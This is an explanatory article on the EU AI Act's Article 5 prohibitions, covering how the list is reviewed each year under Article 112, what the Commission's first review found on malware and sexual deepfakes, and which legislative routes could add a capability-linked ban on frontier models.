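# How the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices can be amended, and whether it could come to cover frontier models

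## What Article 5 prohibits and how the prohibitions are written

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act sets conditions under which companies may sell or use AI, but Article 5 lists banned practices, some with exceptions.

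The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws. Voters in each EU country elect the European Parliament, and the Council of the EU represents the member states' governments. The Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before it becomes law. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, dates the Commission's draft of the AI Act to April 2021 and the compromise on a final text to December 2023. Smuha also describes the Act as product safety law at heart, which explains much of its vocabulary. The drafters treated AI systems much as older EU laws treat toys or lifts, as things that somebody makes, puts on a market and has to keep safe.

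The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describes four categories of AI systems, with stricter rules for those that pose greater risks. Article 5 prohibits systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and EU values. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, may go on sale if they meet requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight. A third category, which includes chatbots and image generators, is subject to disclosure requirements. The Act does not regulate the rest. The Guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation of Article 5 but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

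### The eight original prohibitions

Each of the eight prohibitions applies to an act involving an AI system (placing it on the market, putting it into service or using it), but only when a specified purpose, context or effect is also present.

| Point of Article 5(1) | Practice | What sets the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people | Objective or effect: distorted behaviour, with significant harm at least reasonably likely |
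| (b) | Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Objective or effect, as in (a) |
| (c) | Social scoring | Effect: unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Purpose, where profiling or personality traits are the only basis |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Purpose and method |
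| (f) | Inferring people's emotions | Context: workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data | Purpose: inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
| (h) | Identifying people at a distance in real time | Context and purpose: law enforcement in public spaces, with three exceptions |

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of Article 5. The list of prohibitions now has two more points, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). On the overview page of its *AI Act*, the Commission counts the two as one, for a total of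 nine prohibitions.

### The three forbidden acts

Placing a system on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for it. The European Commission counts access through the cloud or an API (an interface by which one program calls another), as well as downloads and physical copies. A company outside the Union that opens its online service to customers in just one member state has therefore placed it on the Union market.

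Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either to a customer or for the supplier's own use in the Union. The Commission's example is a public authority that builds and deploys its own scoring system to predict fraud by people on household allowances. The Act does not define the third act, "use". The Commission reads it broadly, as covering any moment in a system's life after its release and any misuse, foreseeable or not. An employer who infers the emotions of staff breaches point (f) even if the supplier's contract forbids it. For real-time biometric identification, point (h), the Act prohibits only use, so a company may still sell such a system.

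Building a system is not one of the three acts. The Act excludes research, testing and development before release, apart from testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission accepts that a developer may experiment in the laboratory with techniques that would be unlawful in a consumer product. But the Commission also reads "putting into service" as covering in-house development and deployment. The opening post of *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, points out that the two readings are hard to reconcile and need clarification. Which reading applies matters to a company that runs a powerful system only for its own staff.

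The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Developers who release a system under a free and open-source licence are exempt from many of its rules, but not from Article 5.

### One prohibition word by word

Point (e) shows how much work single words do. It covers AI systems that build up or enlarge "*facial recognition databases* through the *untargeted scraping* of facial images", with the internet or CCTV as the source; the italics here mark the trigger. The European Commission divides the point into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

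1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. The means is an AI tool for untargeted scraping, that is, for automatic collection without a focus on particular people.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The Commission illustrates this with a company that scrapes photographs from social media, turns the faces into mathematical representations and checks any picture a customer uploads against them. The description fits Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. According to the fifth post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Italian and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it 30 million in 2024. Those fines rested on data protection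 law, which regulators were already using against the practice before the AI Act prohibited it.

The ban in point (e) applies only if all its conditions are met. A tool that looks for pictures of one suspect, or of a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted and so falls outside the ban. Scraping voices and scraping without AI also fall outside it. A database that was complete before the ban began, and that nobody expands by the prohibited kind of scraping, is subject only to data protection law. The Commission tries to close one loophole by saying that the ban still covers an operator who gathers everybody's face one group at a time, so that each step looks targeted, if the end result is functionally the same as untargeted scraping.

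The exclusion that matters most for frontier models concerns image generators. Point (e) does not cover a company that collects vast numbers of faces from the internet to train a model that generates fictitious people, because the model does not recognise anyone. Copyright and data protection law may well apply, as the Future of Privacy Forum warns. The ban depends on what the faces are for, not on how many the software can collect or how well it works, so the same software could be prohibited under point (e) for one use and not for another. The Guidelines do give capability a small role, since the Commission considers it enough that the database can be used for recognition, even if it also serves other purposes. But this concerns only the capability of a database that has already been filled by the forbidden method.

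Other points depend on context or effect. Software that detects anger in a voice is banned when an employer uses it on staff, but is only high-risk when used on shoppers. Point (c) bans social scoring only if the score leads to worse treatment, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what the person did. In one of the Commission's examples, a welfare agency breaches the ban by estimating the likelihood of fraud from data such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse or whether the claimant has an internet connection. An estimate from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit could be acceptable. Here too the Commission stretches the wording a little. It reads "leading to" as including systems capable of producing the unfair treatment, because the ban also covers sale, which happens before anyone has been treated unfairly.

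The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that Article 5 prohibits practices rather than technology as such. That seems right for the eight original points.

### Systems, models and chatbots

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system may adapt after release but need not. The article defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many different tasks regardless of how its maker markets it, and can be built into a variety of other systems. This definition excludes unreleased models still in research or prototyping.

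In a chatbot, the model is the trained network that takes in text and produces a continuation. The product that people open in a browser adds an interface, user accounts and a list of topics to refuse. Together, the model and these additions form an AI system. The Act calls this kind a general-purpose AI system because it is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. A single model may be used in many systems, some built by its developer and some by other firms.

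All eight original prohibitions are about AI systems. None of them uses the word "model", although the Act's definition of "placing on the market" covers both models and systems. Models have their own chapter, with separate obligations. The Commission's first draft did not include that chapter, and Smuha attributes its addition to the boom in generative AI, especially after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

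The European Commission applies Article 5 to all AI systems, including general-purpose ones. It expects providers (the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name) not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be directly used in one. If a chatbot is likely to manipulate its users into significant harm, its provider has to build in safeguards before release. The Commission expects less of providers when a prohibition depends on the setting in which a system is used. For example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions often cannot know whether a customer will use it in an office, so it may rely mainly on forbidding that use in its terms and acting on misuse it learns of. A developer of a very capable model that also sells a chatbot is therefore already responsible under Article 5 for what the chatbot is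 likely to do to people, though the capability of the underlying model is not a factor on its own.

### Where the list sits, and what a breach costs

Article 5 is in the body of the Act, while the high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or screening job applicants, are in Annex III. This affects how each list can be changed. Smuha notes that the annexes, unlike the list of prohibited practices, can be updated over time. This difference concerns delegated acts, which the Commission makes itself and which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97 sets out which provisions allow delegated acts, and Article 5 is not among them, so adding a prohibition requires a new law.

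Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to 35 million euros or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two figures. Providers of general-purpose models who break the rules in the Act's chapter on those models face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

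The European Commission argues that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the heaviest fines. A narrow interpretation would weaken any argument that relies on reading one of the existing points broadly to cover frontier models.

The eight prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties followed on 2 August 2025. National authorities are responsible for most enforcement, and some countries divide it among several authorities. France, for instance, gives points (d) to (h) to its data protection authority and splits (a) and (b) between its audiovisual regulator and its consumer protection directorate. The Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

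### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

Article 5 has no entry for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the Act does not use the term. Adding one is at least a recurring possibility, because Article 112(1) obliges the Commission to assess every year whether the list needs amending. The new entry could be a use-type ban, which depends on an AI system's purpose, context or effect, or a capability-linked ban, which depends on what a model or system can do, whatever its intended purpose. The original eight prohibitions are all use-type bans. Could the amendment procedure also add a capability-linked ban that would keep a model off the Union market?

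## What the annual review requires and what the first one found

Article 112(1) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess, once a year from the Act's entry into force, whether to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. The Commission must then submit its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. Most of the article's thirteen paragraphs, published in full on the Commission's *Article 112* page, work on longer cycles. For example, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that.

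### A duty to assess, and a weaker duty to propose

The Commission complies with paragraph 1 once it has made the assessment and submitted its findings, even if it finds that nothing needs to change. Paragraph 1 does not require it to publish the findings, whereas paragraph 3 requires publication of the four-yearly reports on the whole Act. The Commission did publish its first review, however, and has promised to publish the next.

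Paragraph 10 comes closest to requiring the Commission to act. It provides that the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals" to amend the Act, taking particular account of developments in technology, the effects of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights, and progress in the information society. This is an obligation, but the Commission judges whether a proposal is necessary, and it could put off acting by saying that it was still studying the matter. The first review report, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), describes the task even more loosely. If the Commission identifies a need to amend Article 5, it will submit its findings and "consider the need to present a legislative proposal". EU laws normally start with a Commission proposal, so this wording leaves the Commission a lot of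 discretion over whether to begin amending the article.

Under paragraph 8, the member states, their national authorities and the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board, where representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the Act) must give the Commission information when it asks. Under paragraph 9, the Commission must take into account the positions and findings of the AI Board, the Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", but it need not follow them. The Commission would therefore have to consider a Parliament resolution calling for a new prohibition in its assessment. The phrase "other relevant bodies or sources" also looks broad enough to include a court judgment or the results of a laboratory's safety tests.

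Paragraph 11 requires the AI Office, the Commission department that prepares the review, to "undertake to develop an objective and participative methodology" for evaluating levels of risk and for including new systems in the lists, and it expressly names the Article 5 list. It also ties the methodology to the criteria "outlined in the relevant Articles". This is hard to apply to Article 5, which contains no criteria for changing its list, unlike the detailed criteria Article 7 provides for changing Annex III.

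### When the yearly reviews end

Article 112(1) requires the yearly reviews only while the Commission holds its power under Article 97 to adopt delegated acts. The current wording of Article 97 comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main period for these powers is five years from 1 August 2024, ending in summer 2029. It renews for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end, which puts the deadline for an objection around the start of May 2029. The Commission must report on its use of the powers at least nine months before the end, which puts that deadline in autumn 2028. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the powers at any time.

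Renewal is therefore the default, and the reviews will probably continue into the 2030s. But tying them to Article 97 is odd, because none of the powers in that article extends to Article 5. If the Council blocked renewal because it disliked how the Commission had been changing the high-risk list, the yearly review of the prohibitions would end too, even though nobody had objected to it. The four-yearly report on the whole Act would continue, with the next one after 2029 due in 2033.

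The Digital Omnibus on AI has made the end date for the annual reviews slightly less clear. It gave the Commission two further powers with a separate five-year period, which began on 27 July 2026. Article 97 now contains one period ending in 2029 and another ending in 2031, but Article 112(1) still refers only to "the period". The earlier date is the more natural reading, since that period covers the power to amend Annex III, the other list under review. The question matters in practice only if somebody blocks the renewal.

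### How Article 5 got into the clause

The review clause fits the prohibitions awkwardly because it began as a rule about Annex III alone. In its 2021 draft of the Act, the European Commission proposed to assess Annex III once a year, with no end date because it also proposed to hold its delegated powers indefinitely. The draft did not require the Commission to send its findings to anyone, but it already contained the sentence about submitting appropriate proposals "if necessary".

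The member states at first wanted to make the reviews less frequent. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), a compromise text that the French presidency circulated in May 2022, moved the assessment of Annex III to every 24 months. It limited the delegated powers to five years with automatic renewal, tied the assessments to that period, and added a duty to present the findings to the Parliament and the Council. It also required a review of Annex I, which at that stage listed AI techniques, but still did not require one of the prohibitions.

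The European Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One amendment restored the yearly review and applied it to three lists: the high-risk uses, the prohibited practices and the systems with transparency duties. Another introduced the "objective and participative methodology". The Parliament also wanted the Commission to consult stakeholders for each review, attach the results to its report, and act on a recommendation from the AI Office, which in the Parliament's version was to be an independent body.

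In the final text, the yearly interval and the reference to Article 5 match the Parliament's version, and the end date matches the Council's. The transparency list is now reviewed every four years. The express duty to consult stakeholders was removed, and only the word "participative" remains. Because the AI Office became part of the Commission, the Commission now designs the method it uses to assess whether its own proposals are needed.

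This explains why parts of Article 112 suit Article 5 so badly. An end date linked to delegated powers and criteria "outlined in the relevant Articles" make sense for an annex that the Commission can amend by delegated act. The negotiators added the prohibitions to a mechanism built for such annexes, but did not write the provisions that the prohibitions needed.

### The two conditions for a new prohibition

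Article 7 sets a test for adding uses to Annex III. The Commission may add a use only if the systems are intended for one of the eight areas the annex already names and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already on the list. The article also lists factors to weigh, such as how widely people are likely to use the system, what data it processes and how much harm it has done or could do.

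For Article 5 the European Commission acknowledged that it had inferred the criteria "from the underlying rationale of the legislation". Its main source was recital 28, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which describes the prohibited practices as particularly harmful and abusive because they contradict the EU's values and the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also relied on Article 5(8), which leaves prohibitions in other EU laws untouched, and concluded that the Act's prohibitions should mainly fill gaps in those laws. From this it derived "at least two cumulative conditions":

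1. New or emerging AI practices undermine EU values or Charter rights and freedoms, and the current list in Article 5 does not cover them.
2. A regulatory gap remains despite other EU legislation, so that a review of the prohibitions is needed to cover the harmful practices fully.

"Cumulative" means that both conditions must hold, and "at least" allows for others, which the Commission did apply. It asked for "substantial evidence" that the existing prohibitions fall short, and it required a practice to be especially harmful and abusive, a threshold of severity that neither numbered condition states explicitly. It rejected some suggestions from the public because they did not meet this threshold, given how far AI had developed and what incidents had been recorded.

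These conditions are the Commission's working method and have no legal force. Article 5 does not contain them, the Parliament and the Council never voted on them, and the Commission could revise them in its next report without amending any law. They also do not bind the Parliament or the Council in legislative negotiations. If a ban on frontier models failed one of the conditions, this Commission would have a reason not to propose it, but that is a much weaker obstacle than a rule in the Act or the Treaties.

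The first condition also differs from paragraph 10, under which the Commission must consider effects on health and safety as well as on fundamental rights when it decides whether to propose amendments. The condition mentions only values and Charter rights. The difference may turn out to be small, since the Charter protects life and the integrity of the person, and somebody worried about physical danger could argue in those terms. But they would have to present an accident risk as a rights violation for it to fit the test.

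The second condition is hard to define precisely. The existence of another law cannot be decisive alone, because the Commission accepted that other EU acts approach problems from different angles, with different means of enforcement, and so might not deal sufficiently with an unacceptable practice. The Commission did not say how much overlap is too much, and its treatment of two proposals, on malware and on sexual deepfakes, suggests that it has no standard for deciding this.

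### Whom the Commission asked

The evidence came from the member states, a public consultation and databases of AI incidents. The European Commission collected nearly all of it between May and July 2025.

The Commission consulted the member states through four subgroups of the AI Board. The subgroup on prohibitions met on 13 May 2025. The subgroups on high-risk systems, law enforcement and financial services met between 13 May and 5 June. A majority of the member states present saw no need to change the Article 5 list. Nine confirmed this in writing, and the subgroup's two observers took a similar view. The Commission did not state how many countries attended or how many disagreed.

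The member states thought it was too early to tell whether the list was complete, because the prohibitions had applied for little more than three months when the subgroup met, and enforcement had not started. With few concrete cases and little data, they preferred to return to the question later. That position is reasonable, but it is almost no evidence about whether the list has gaps. Experience of enforcing the existing bans is more useful for judging how well they work than for spotting a harmful practice that none of them covers.

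The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses. It mainly covered the rules for high-risk systems but included several questions on the two lists. Organisations sent 409 of the responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations, 56 from civil society organisations and 24 from research institutes, universities and think tanks. The other 138 came from individuals, 34 of whom described themselves as providers of an AI system.

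Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional prohibitions, which works out at somewhere around 55 or 60 responses. The Commission also wrote that "a significant number" considered the current list sufficient. A footnote reveals how it counted them: it included everybody who left the question blank. A company that responded in order to complain about the rules for recruitment software, and had no opinion on Article 5 at all, would appear among those content with the list. The figure of 10% is worth having, since it counts people who took the trouble to suggest something. The apparent satisfaction of the rest is worth very little. (For Annex III, where the Commission counted silence the same way, about 20% wanted changes or additions.)

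### How it used the incident data

The Commission took its evidence of actual harm from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to gather reports of harms and near harms, mostly from the news media. The monitor listed 3,791 incidents worldwide between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted all of them into six categories and examined only the last two closely. It gave rough shares instead of exact counts because the database's short summaries often gave too little detail to classify an incident firmly.

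| Category | Examples | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act's scope, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses | Almost half |
| Annex I: AI in products under EU safety law | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles | 10% |
| Article 50: transparency duties | Deepfakes without a watermark | Not stated |
| Hypothetical risks, with no harm at the time of reporting | Not stated | Not stated |
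| Possibly relevant to Article 5 | Emotion recognition at work, sexual deepfakes, scams | 20% |
| Possibly relevant to Annex III | Border control, hiring and firing, access to benefits | 10% |

The last two rows make up the roughly 30% of incidents that the European Commission selected for detailed analysis. About two-thirds of those, or roughly 750 incidents, concerned Article 5. Some fell under an existing prohibition, while the summaries of others gave too little detail to tell. A "considerable number" involved practices that looked similar to the prohibited ones in harm and abusiveness but that Article 5 did not clearly cover. The Commission tested these against its criteria.

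This is the most substantial part of the review, and it produced the main finding. But as the Commission admitted, the reports are incomplete and unverified, and many concern events outside Europe. A database built from news coverage will also tend to contain more of what journalists find easy to report, so it may record a case of a schoolgirl's fake nude but miss a system that quietly steers people into bad loans.

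The decision to set hypothetical risks aside has larger consequences. The Commission analysed only damage that had occurred, or had been reasonably likely to occur, because of an incident. By its figures, the hypothetical and transparency cases together made up little more than a tenth of the total, so the exclusion probably changed few results this time. But under this method, a practice normally has to cause harm, or nearly cause it, and be reported in the news before this part of the review can detect it. That works tolerably well for harms that affect one person at a time, but badly for a rare and very large danger, where the first recorded incident may be the one the law was supposed to prevent.

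Article 112 does not require this filter. Paragraph 11 refers to evaluating "risk levels", which concern what could happen, and paragraph 10 calls for attention to developments in technology. The Commission indicated that it would also monitor technological developments and emerging risks in its next assessment, so it may be widening its approach.

### The malware suggestion

In the first review report, one member state, which the European Commission did not name, suggested assessing whether Article 5 should prohibit AI systems "intended to develop or distribute malware" that could endanger fundamental rights, compromise databases or damage critical infrastructure. Of the ideas in the report, this one is the closest to current worries about frontier models.

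The Commission replied that various EU laws seemed to cover these risks sufficiently. It cited examples such as the EU's recent cybersecurity legislation, including the Cyber Solidarity Act, and Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems. The suggestion therefore failed the second condition of the Commission's own test. The Commission still flagged the issue for further monitoring and assessment, so it can return to it in a later review without anyone having to raise it again.

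Even if the Commission had accepted the idea, the result would have been a use-type ban, like the eight original prohibitions. The suggested wording depends on what a system is intended to do, so it would have covered a tool that criminals sell for writing ransomware but not a general-purpose model that its developer markets for ordinary programming, even if the model could write equally good ransomware.

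The Commission did not discuss general-purpose AI models in the report, and none of the suggested prohibitions it described would ban a model for its capabilities. It described only a selection of the suggestions, so some of the 55 or 60 respondents who wanted additions may have asked for such a ban.

### What else the Commission put under watch

Many respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition beyond workplaces and education, and several worried about the technology's use in sensitive settings such as migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need for a change because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people there. Such evidence was unlikely to exist, since those rules had not begun to apply. The Commission flagged the area for further consideration.

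Several respondents also raised deliberately addictive designs and "dark patterns", which are interface designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Commission considered that points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1), on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, already cover the worst cases, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) provide further protection. It took a similar view of scams. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money may breach point (a) if the financial harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link between the harm and the AI system. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" before it decides whether point (a) is broad enough.

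AI companions and mental-support chatbots came up under both lists. One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and members of the public also raised them in connection with the prohibitions. The Commission answered that the most harmful ones may already fall under points (a) and (b), that some count as medical devices, and that it would watch how the market develops over the coming years.

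The Commission dismissed other proposed bans more briefly. It listed AI in migration management, voice clones in consumer applications and AI-generated personas for political messaging as examples that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition, but gave no separate reasons for each.

### The one gap it found

The exception was sexual deepfakes. The Commission had to decide whether the existing list covered AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It concluded that the only plausible candidates, points (a) and (b), did not apply. Both cover systems that distort a person's behaviour in a way that harms them or others. An application that generates a fake nude from someone's photograph does not distort that person's behaviour, and they may never have used it.

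The European Commission's reasoning is convincing on the first condition but surprisingly weak on the second. It reported a potential regulatory gap without examining, in that passage, what other EU law does about such images, even though it does quite a lot. When the European Union later justified the new prohibitions in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, it described them as aligned with two existing directives, one on the sexual abuse of children and the other on violence against women, and noted that the same conduct may also be a crime.

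Existing law was a reason to reject the malware suggestion but not the one on sexual deepfakes, probably because of the difference in evidence. Sexual deepfakes turned up repeatedly in the incident data and in the consultation, whereas only one government had mentioned malware. Another possible explanation is that criminal law punishes the person who makes or shares an image, while a prohibition in Article 5 keeps the tool off the market. But the same distinction applies to malware, where the 2013 directive concerns the attacks. If the evidence does explain the difference, the second condition is more a matter of judgement than a legal test, and strong enough evidence of harm can outweigh considerable overlap with other laws.

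The Commission described the gap as concerning systems "intended or capable of generating" such material. Its account of what Article 5 was missing therefore includes capability, though only the capability to produce one narrow kind of output.

The Commission's conclusion noted the gap for further analysis, and the finding did not lead directly to a proposal. Legislative negotiators had already reached a political agreement on a ban on 7 May 2026, nearly two weeks before the date of the report, according to the Portuguese government notice digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026). According to the notice, the Commission's report refers to this agreement. The version the Council received does not, and one of its footnotes still describes the Omnibus as under negotiation.

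### A late report on old evidence

The first year after the Act entered into force ended on 1 August 2025. That June, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, that the Commission had postponed the review to the autumn because it had more urgent work on the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August. By March 2026 the target had moved to April, according to *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which described the August 2025 deadline as missed. The Commission adopted the report on 20 May 2026, more than nine months after that deadline.

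The delay matters more because the Commission did not use it to gather newer material. Its incident data stopped at 31 May 2025 and its consultation closed that July, so the evidence was between ten months and a year old on publication. The Commission also wrote that a more substantive evaluation of Article 5 would become possible only after the prohibitions had applied for at least a year, but by publication they had already applied for more than fifteen months.

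The main finding was not new either. Bertuzzi reported in March that the Commission had already told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. By then, lawmakers and governments were pushing for an explicit prohibition in the Omnibus talks. In principle, an annual review should be where the need for a new prohibition is first identified, but legislators had found this need and acted on it before the review recorded it.

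Some of this is to be expected in a first assessment, because the AI Office had to invent a method while preparing for the rules on general-purpose models. The second assessment should have better material. The Commission considers it due in 2026 and has promised to publish the findings once they are final. It plans to coordinate monitoring with the AI Board and national authorities, especially in the areas it has flagged, which include malware. It has also encouraged the authorities that enforce the Act to consider whether Article 5 deals adequately with "malicious and specific applications with a high potential for misuse". This gives national regulators a way to raise a new practice with the Commission without waiting for a consultation.

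### Whether anyone could enforce the timetable

If the Commission is late again, the obvious legal remedy is to sue it under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers an institution's unlawful failure to act. Member states and the other EU institutions can bring such a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, but they must first call on the Commission to act. If it has not defined its position within two months, they have two more months to sue.

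The Parliament or a member state would have a fair argument, since "once a year" is a clear interval and the Commission must submit its findings. But Article 112(1) sets no date for submitting them, so the Commission might reply that it carried out the first assessment in 2025, when it gathered the evidence, and was only slow to write it up. It might also dispute whether Article 265 covers a report that changes nobody's legal position. A company or campaign group would have a harder case. Private parties can use Article 265 only where an institution has failed to address an act to them, other than a recommendation or an opinion, and the Commission addresses these findings to the Parliament and the Council.

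A case of this kind could easily last longer than the delay it challenged, and the Commission could end it by delivering the report. Even a successful applicant would obtain only an assessment. The Court could establish that the Commission had to complete its review, but the words "if necessary" in paragraph 10 would still leave the Commission to decide whether a new prohibition should follow.

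## Who can propose a new prohibition and how it becomes law

If an annual review finds a gap in Article 5, filling it takes a new law. The Commission has to propose that law, but the Parliament and the Council can add a prohibition during negotiations even if the proposal didn't include one.

### Why the Commission cannot add a prohibition itself

If the Parliament and the Council wanted to let the Commission amend Article 5 by delegated act, as it can amend Annex III, they would face a limit in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which, together with the Treaty on European Union (TEU), sets out what the institutions may do. Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), a law may delegate only the power to supplement or amend its "non-essential elements", so the legislature must decide the essential ones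 itself.

The Treaty does not define "essential". The leading judgment on the word concerns rules for border guards patrolling at sea, which the Council adopted in 2010 using its powers to implement an existing law. The rules allowed guards to search ships, seize them and take the people on board to a particular place. The Parliament sued, and the Court of Justice of the EU annulled the rules in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012). It reasoned that provisions are essential if adopting them involves political choices that belong to the legislature, and that powers which interfere this much with fundamental rights need the legislature's involvement. The rules came from an older system than delegated acts, but den Heijer and Tauschinsky (2013) observe in *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* that Article 290 has made the question of such limits newly relevant.

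A new entry in Article 5 looks essential by that test, because it bans a product from the whole Union market, exposes sellers to the Act's highest fines, and requires a decision about whose interests take priority. A general power for the Commission to add prohibitions would probably not survive a legal challenge.

A narrower power might be lawful. If the legislature wrote a capability-linked ban itself, it could perhaps let the Commission update a technical figure in it, as the Act already does for the thresholds that determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The legislature would still have made the basic political choice. But if the figure determined which models Europeans could buy, an opponent would have a decent argument that it was an essential element of the law too.

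### The shorter procedure for Annex III

The high-risk list shows what the prohibitions are missing. In the 2025 consultation, respondents pointed out that Annex III does not clearly cover software that screens prospective tenants. Suppose the Commission decided to add it. It would first have to show that the software meets the test in Article 7, presumably under the existing area of essential services. The remaining steps are in the European Commission's *Article 97*:

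1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state has designated.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. They have three months to object, and either of them can extend this by another three.
4. The act enters into force if neither objects. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

The Parliament can object to a new high-risk use only by a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council only by a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population). If neither objects, the Commission's addition takes effect. A government that opposes a new high-risk use therefore needs a qualified majority in the Council to stop it, but can block a new prohibition by preventing its supporters from reaching one.

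The Commission can also use this procedure to modify or remove uses, but adding a new area to the annex would take legislation. The Commission also cannot use the procedure to ban anything. If tenant-screening software were on the high-risk list, for example, it could still be sold, subject to obligations.

### Who may propose and who may only ask

Article 17(2) TEU allows the EU to adopt legislation only on a proposal from the Commission, unless the Treaties provide otherwise. The exceptions in Article 289(4) TFEU let a group of member states, the Parliament or certain other institutions initiate legislation in specific cases. None of those cases covers internal market laws such as the AI Act.

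The Parliament can ask for a proposal under Article 225 TFEU, again with 361 votes. If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons, but the Parliament cannot draft the law itself. The Parliament complained that, until 2019, most of the requests it had adopted since 2011 led to no appropriate proposal, and that the Commission generally missed its deadlines. Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2019, before taking office as Commission president, to answer such requests with a legislative act.

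That promise has already been tested on AI. In October 2020 the Parliament asked for laws on the ethics of AI and on liability for the damage it causes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and a directive on AI liability in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the directive because it expected no agreement, so a request that leads to a proposal can still end without a law. In *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, the Parliament called in 2022 for a general right to propose laws itself, which would require changing the Treaties.

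The Council can make a similar request under Article 241 TFEU, and the Commission must again explain a refusal. The request needs only a simple majority, which the Council of the EU's *Simple majority* puts at 14 members, regardless of their populations. Fourteen governments could therefore ask for a ban on frontier models even if they lacked the votes to pass it. Under the same article, they can also ask the Commission for a study, which might be more useful for a ban that depends on disputed technical evidence.

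Citizens have the weakest right to request a proposal. Under Article 11(4) TEU, a million of them can invite the Commission to make one. The signatures must reach minimum numbers in at least a quarter of member states, currently seven, and organisers have a year to gather them. The Commission then has six months to reply and may refuse to make a proposal, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2019. Campaigners used this process in 2021 to seek a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but their initiative, Reclaim Your Face, fell far short of a million signatures.

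### What the Act's advisory bodies can do

The AI Board has the clearest role of the bodies that the AI Act set up. Under Article 66, it can issue recommendations and written opinions on whether Article 5 needs revising, without waiting for the Commission to ask. Its members represent the same governments that vote in the Council, so the Commission could also use an opinion in favour of a new ban to gauge likely support there.

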